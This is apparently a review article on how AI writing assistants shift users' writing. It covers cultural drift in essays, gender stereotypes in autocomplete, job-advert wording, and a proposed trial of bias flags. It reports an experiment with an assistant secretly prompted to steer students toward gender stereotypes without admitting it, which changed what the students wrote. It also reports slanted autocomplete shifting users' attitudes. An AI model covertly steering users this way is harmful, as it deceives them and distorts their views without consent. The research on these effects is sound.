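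The evidence of a drift in style is better. The researchers used embeddings to measure how similar Indian and American essays on the same topic were. Average similarity rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it. Some of that rise would occur if everyone picked up the model's phrasing, and essays from the same country also became more alike. The team therefore compared writers who had AI suggestions with writers from the other country who did not. The suggestions moved Indians' essays towards the Americans' unassisted style by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans' essays towards the Indians' by 0.12. Both shifts are small, but the first is nearly twice as large as the second.

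A simple classifier was also less accurate at telling the two groups apart when they wrote with AI. It identified the writer's country correctly for 83.5% of essays, compared with 90.6% without AI. For the emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. A request for leave rarely mentions food or festivals, so the change went beyond what people chose to write about. Corrected grammar doesn't explain it, because the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

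Pairs of essays show some of the lost detail. One Indian participant writing without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps. Another, writing with AI, described family gatherings, gifts and a time of "happiness and warmth". An unassisted essay on biryani described a Malabar recipe with nutmeg, served with lemon pickle and date chutney, while an assisted one praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices". The researchers picked these pairs as illustrations, so they don't show how often essays lost detail.

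The model had less effect on which foods and festivals people chose. Three of the 24 Indians who wrote without AI wrote about Christmas, compared with five of the 36 who used it, which is almost the same share. Sushi appeared in three assisted essays and no unassisted ones. The share who chose an Indian public figure was 54% without AI and 44% with it, but the groups are too small to support a firm conclusion about that difference.

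### When suggestions go against the writer's own default

Writers have default assumptions too. Baumler and Daumé (2024), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, had 414 people continue seven story openings on their phones, such as "I went to the doctor yesterday. The doctor said that". Of these, 340 saw up to three suggestions for the next word, as on an ordinary phone keyboard, and 74 saw none. The suggestions came from Llama 2, which the researchers instructed to follow a stereotype in some stories and go against it in others. The table shows the ratio of men to women among the characters people wrote.

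| Character | No suggestions | Model suggests a man | Model suggests a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| Detective | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |

Suggestions of a male character had no significant effect, presumably because most people would have written one anyway. Suggestions of a female character had a large effect, but in the detective stories, which the researchers analysed word by word, people were less likely to accept words that made the character a woman. Even when every suggestion was for a female character, female characters never outnumbered male ones.

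Baumler and Daumé estimate that if a model suggested women for 26.3% of fictional detectives, the share of real US detectives who were women in 2023, only 17.7% of the detectives in the finished stories would be women. A developer who wanted 26.3% in the stories would need a model that suggested women 52.2% of the time. These estimates assume a straight line between the two extremes that the experiment tested, and no participant used a model that suggested a mixture of genders.

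Most current chatbots write more women than men in stories about workers, so their default is often the opposite of these writers' default. When a person writes the story and the model only suggests words, the result will probably include fewer women than the model would write alone. When someone asks for a whole story and uses it unchanged, the story keeps the model's default.

### Students with a biased assistant

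Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) tested a longer form of writing help in *Contaminated Collaboration*. They gave 123 university students a short biography of a fictional student and asked for a career plan of at least 200 words. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns.

Forty students wrote without AI. Another 41 could consult Llama 3.3 with a neutral system prompt to suggest careers based only on the person's experience and skills. The remaining 42 used the same model with a deliberately biased prompt to steer men towards stereotypically male jobs and women towards stereotypically female ones, without admitting it. Students in both AI groups had to send at least three messages, but they wrote the final text themselves.

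A classifier labelled each sentence as "agentic", meaning that it described goals, independence or achievement, or "communal", meaning that it described warmth or cooperation. The researchers then compared essays about men with essays about women:

agentic gap = average agentic share in essays about men − average agentic share in essays about women

They also checked whether the recommended job was stereotypical, meaning that more than 60% of US workers in that job share the person's gender.

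| Assistant | Agentic sentences, essays about men | Agentic sentences, essays about women | Gap | Essays whose job fits the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 63% | 12 points | 45% |
| Neutral | 68% | 64% | 3 points | 39% |
| Deliberately biased | 72% | 48% | 24 points | 71% |

The biased assistant changed what students wrote about women but had little effect on their essays about men. Students who used it recommended a mostly female job for 70% of the women, compared with 15% among students who used the neutral assistant. Nobody in either AI group reported noticing anything unusual. Students with the biased assistant rated its influence on their recommendations slightly lower than the neutral group rated that of its own assistant.

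This experiment is good evidence that people can absorb a bias that someone has put into an assistant. It is weak evidence about ordinary chatbots, because one prompt demanded stereotypes and the other steered the model away from them. The biographies also stated the person's gender, so the experiment measures how someone of a known gender is treated, not which gender is assumed by default.

Hossain and colleagues suggest that a neutral assistant may reduce people's own stereotyping. However, the drop from 45% to 39% was far from statistically significant, and the measure favors the neutral assistant. It counts recommending a mostly male job for a woman as going against the stereotype, so recommending mostly male jobs for everyone can lower the score. Students who used the neutral assistant recommended such jobs for about 60% of women and about 60% of men.

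An earlier experiment found no transfer at all. Wambsganss, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models*, studied 231 students who reviewed business plans in German. Of these, 179 worked online on the same plan, some of them with suggestions from GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and some with none. The other 52 were in a classroom and received advice from an older kind of software. The researchers scored each word by how often it appeared near male and female words:

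bias of a word = log(probability near male words / probability near female words)

A score of zero means no lean. The averages for the four online groups ranged from −0.10 to 0.12, with no significant differences between them.

The two results are compatible. The suggestions in the German study had almost no measurable gender bias, even though GPT-2's internal word embeddings tied careers to male names, so the students had little bias to pick up. The plan was about ski instruction, which gave them little reason to mention anyone's gender. Wambsganss and colleagues point out that a medical case might have turned out differently, because German has separate words for male and female doctors.

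### Warnings and highlighted words

Telling people about a bias they haven't noticed doesn't always stop it from influencing them. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues with slanted autocomplete. The views they expressed afterwards moved towards the assistant's. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that they had warned people before and after writing, and "nothing helped".

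Warnings worked better in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), where a short general warning reduced the change in people's attitudes and beliefs by about 46% across two experiments with 3,208 people. Perhaps people recognise a political argument as persuasion more easily than a few words suggested in grey at the end of their own sentence. Neither study looked at assumptions about a character's gender or a reader's country, which may not involve an argument that people could resist.

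A label that only mentions AI seems to have very little effect on whether people agree with stereotypes. In *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) showed 122 Spanish speakers both well-established facts about gender and stereotyped claims from Google's autocomplete, such as "Men suppress their feelings". Telling people that AI had produced some of the statements did not change how far they agreed with the stereotyped ones, and the median stayed at 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. But the label never identified the AI's statements or described them as biased, so the study tested only a mild warning.

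A flag is more specific than either kind of notice, because it marks a passage. The closest evidence comes from research on decisions, which Baumler and Daumé summarise. Schoeffer and colleagues had people guess someone's occupation from a biography with an AI's help. When the software highlighted the gendered words behind the AI's guess, people trusted the AI's fairness less, disagreed with it more and relied less on stereotypes. When it highlighted words about the job instead, their decisions became more stereotyped than those of people working alone.

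In a study of loan applications by Goyal and colleagues, highlighting the role of gender helped people notice unfairness, but their decisions still became less fair. Telling people explicitly about the AI's biases reduced the problem. A tool that only highlights "his" may therefore not be enough, and it should probably also explain that the request never specified a man.

### Job advertisements

Job adverts are a good place to test rewriting, because researchers can count who applies. The results depend on what changes in the text.

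*The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process* (Castilla and Rho, 2023) examines the tone of English job adverts in two studies. The first covered 296,000 US postings and 487,000 job seekers, according to ERE, a recruitment trade site. WIA Report's *Study Finds That Altering Gender-Based Language in Job Postings Does Little* (2023) describes the second, an experiment with 2,500 job seekers. Each person saw the same job described in feminine, masculine or neutral wording, from a recruiter who was female, male or of no stated gender. Words such as "compassionate" and "committed" counted as feminine, and "aggressive" and "decisive" as masculine. Neither the wording nor the recruiter's gender had a significant effect on whether women applied.

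*The Gender of Opportunity* (Gorny, Nieken and Trenkle, 2026) reports a large field experiment on a German job platform that replaced generic masculine job titles with gender-fair ones. Applications from women in business and management rose by roughly 50%, and those from men did not fall. Women also clicked on the adverts more often, so the title affected them before they read the rest.

Del Carpio and Fujiwara (2023), in *Spillovers and Scalability in Job Ad Experiments*, found an effect in the same direction. On a Spanish-language platform for technology jobs, adverts randomly assigned gender-neutral language attracted more women. An earlier version of the paper, *Do Gender-Neutral Job Ads Promote Diversity?*, reported a higher share of women only for non-remote jobs in certain fields, so the same gain may not occur everywhere.

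A plausible explanation is that readers can take a masculine job title as a description of the person the employer wants, while "decisive" describes a quality that women can also claim. If that is right, there is a stronger case for tools such as Inclusify, which look for the generic masculine, than for tools that soften the adjectives in English adverts. *Effects of gender sensitive language in job listings* (Hetjens and Hartmann, 2024) used data from the German job site StepStone and found that the link between inclusive titles and views by women varied with the type of wording. This is a correlation, and employers who already attract women may also write their adverts differently. *Language in job advertisements*, an analysis of 28.6 million British adverts, found that wording and the make-up of the workforce influence each other.

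Changing the content of a job advert can attract more applicants without changing the gender balance. In *Words matter*, Abraham, Hallermeier and Stein (2024) removed optional qualifications from adverts for over 600 corporate jobs at Uber and randomly showed 60,000 people either the original or the edited versions. The edited adverts drew 7% more applications, with similar increases for women and men.

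These experiments tested wording that researchers had chosen. An employer who relies on a checker also depends on how it rates wording. *Towards gender-inclusive job postings* (Mihaljević, Müller and colleagues, 2022) ran about 160,000 adverts through four tools sold in Germany and found that their assessments differed, although all four tools draw on the same psychological research.

### What gender-diverse users noticed and wanted

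Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 people (nine non-binary or transgender, eight women and eight men) for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*. The researchers showed participants stories that the free version of ChatGPT had written in February 2024. The stories were about a man, a woman, a non-binary person or just "a person" doing something such as buying a car or applying for jobs.

ChatGPT usually gave the unspecified person a gender. In 40 such stories, it used "she" in 22, "he" in 15 and no pronoun in three. Participants noticed this, but not all of them minded. One man thought either choice was fine in a single story, and that only an unequal distribution might be a bias. Some non-binary participants liked the lack of gendered assumptions in the more neutral stories, while others felt these stories left them out.

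Participants were more critical of the stories about non-binary people, which tended to revolve around gender. One said, "We're reducing the identity of a non-binary person to a struggle." Participants also had problems when they used ChatGPT themselves. One said it kept replacing their androgynous name with women's names, and another said it corrected their slang without being asked.

Several participants wanted the model to ask before assuming a gender, and one suggested that it offer several answers to choose from. Gaba and colleagues therefore propose that the model could respond to a vague request about an engineer by asking which gender and pronouns to use. Nobody in the study tried such a version, so we can't tell from the interviews how soon people would tire of the questions.

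### What a trial of flags should measure

None of these experiments tested a tool that flags a model's unsupported assumptions while someone writes, but they do suggest how such a tool could go wrong.

Writers may ignore the flags. Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment accepted only 12.3% of suggestions, and 68.8% of those they rejected disappeared within half a second because they kept typing. Writers could easily type past a mid-sentence flag in the same way, so flags may work better once the draft is finished. False alarms would make writers more likely to ignore flags, and they can outnumber correct flags when real cases are rare.

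The opposite risk is that writers trust whatever the tool leaves unmarked. If a checker flags "his" but covers only gender, someone may conclude that the references to dollars and Thanksgiving in the next sentence are fine. The students who noticed nothing odd about a biased assistant give some reason to worry, but the experiment did not include a checker.

A tool that removes an assumption can also remove the writer's voice. Agarwal and colleagues cite research in which suggestions made people less satisfied and feel less ownership of the text, and the professional writers who tried Fabula complained of bland characters. A flag that leaves the wording to the writer should do less damage than an automatic rewrite, but that too needs testing.

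A useful trial would give all the writers the same ordinary chatbot and assign them at random to one of four groups: no help, a general warning, flags with an explanation and alternatives, or automatic rewriting. Before seeing any text, they would note which details they wanted and which they didn't care about. Researchers could then count the unwanted assumptions that survived and the wanted details that people removed because of a false alarm. They should also record the time taken and the flags dismissed. They should leave a few assumptions unflagged on purpose, to see whether people with the tool miss more of them than people without it. Readers who don't know which group a text came from could judge whether it still sounds like its writer.

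Such a trial would need more people than most of the experiments above. Suppose that 60% of texts keep an unwanted assumption without help, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 45%:

writers per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) / (0.60 − 0.45)² ≈ 170

A study with four groups would need about 680 writers. Hossain and colleagues had around 40 in each group. That was enough to detect the effect of an assistant built to be biased, but probably too few to detect a smaller benefit from flags.
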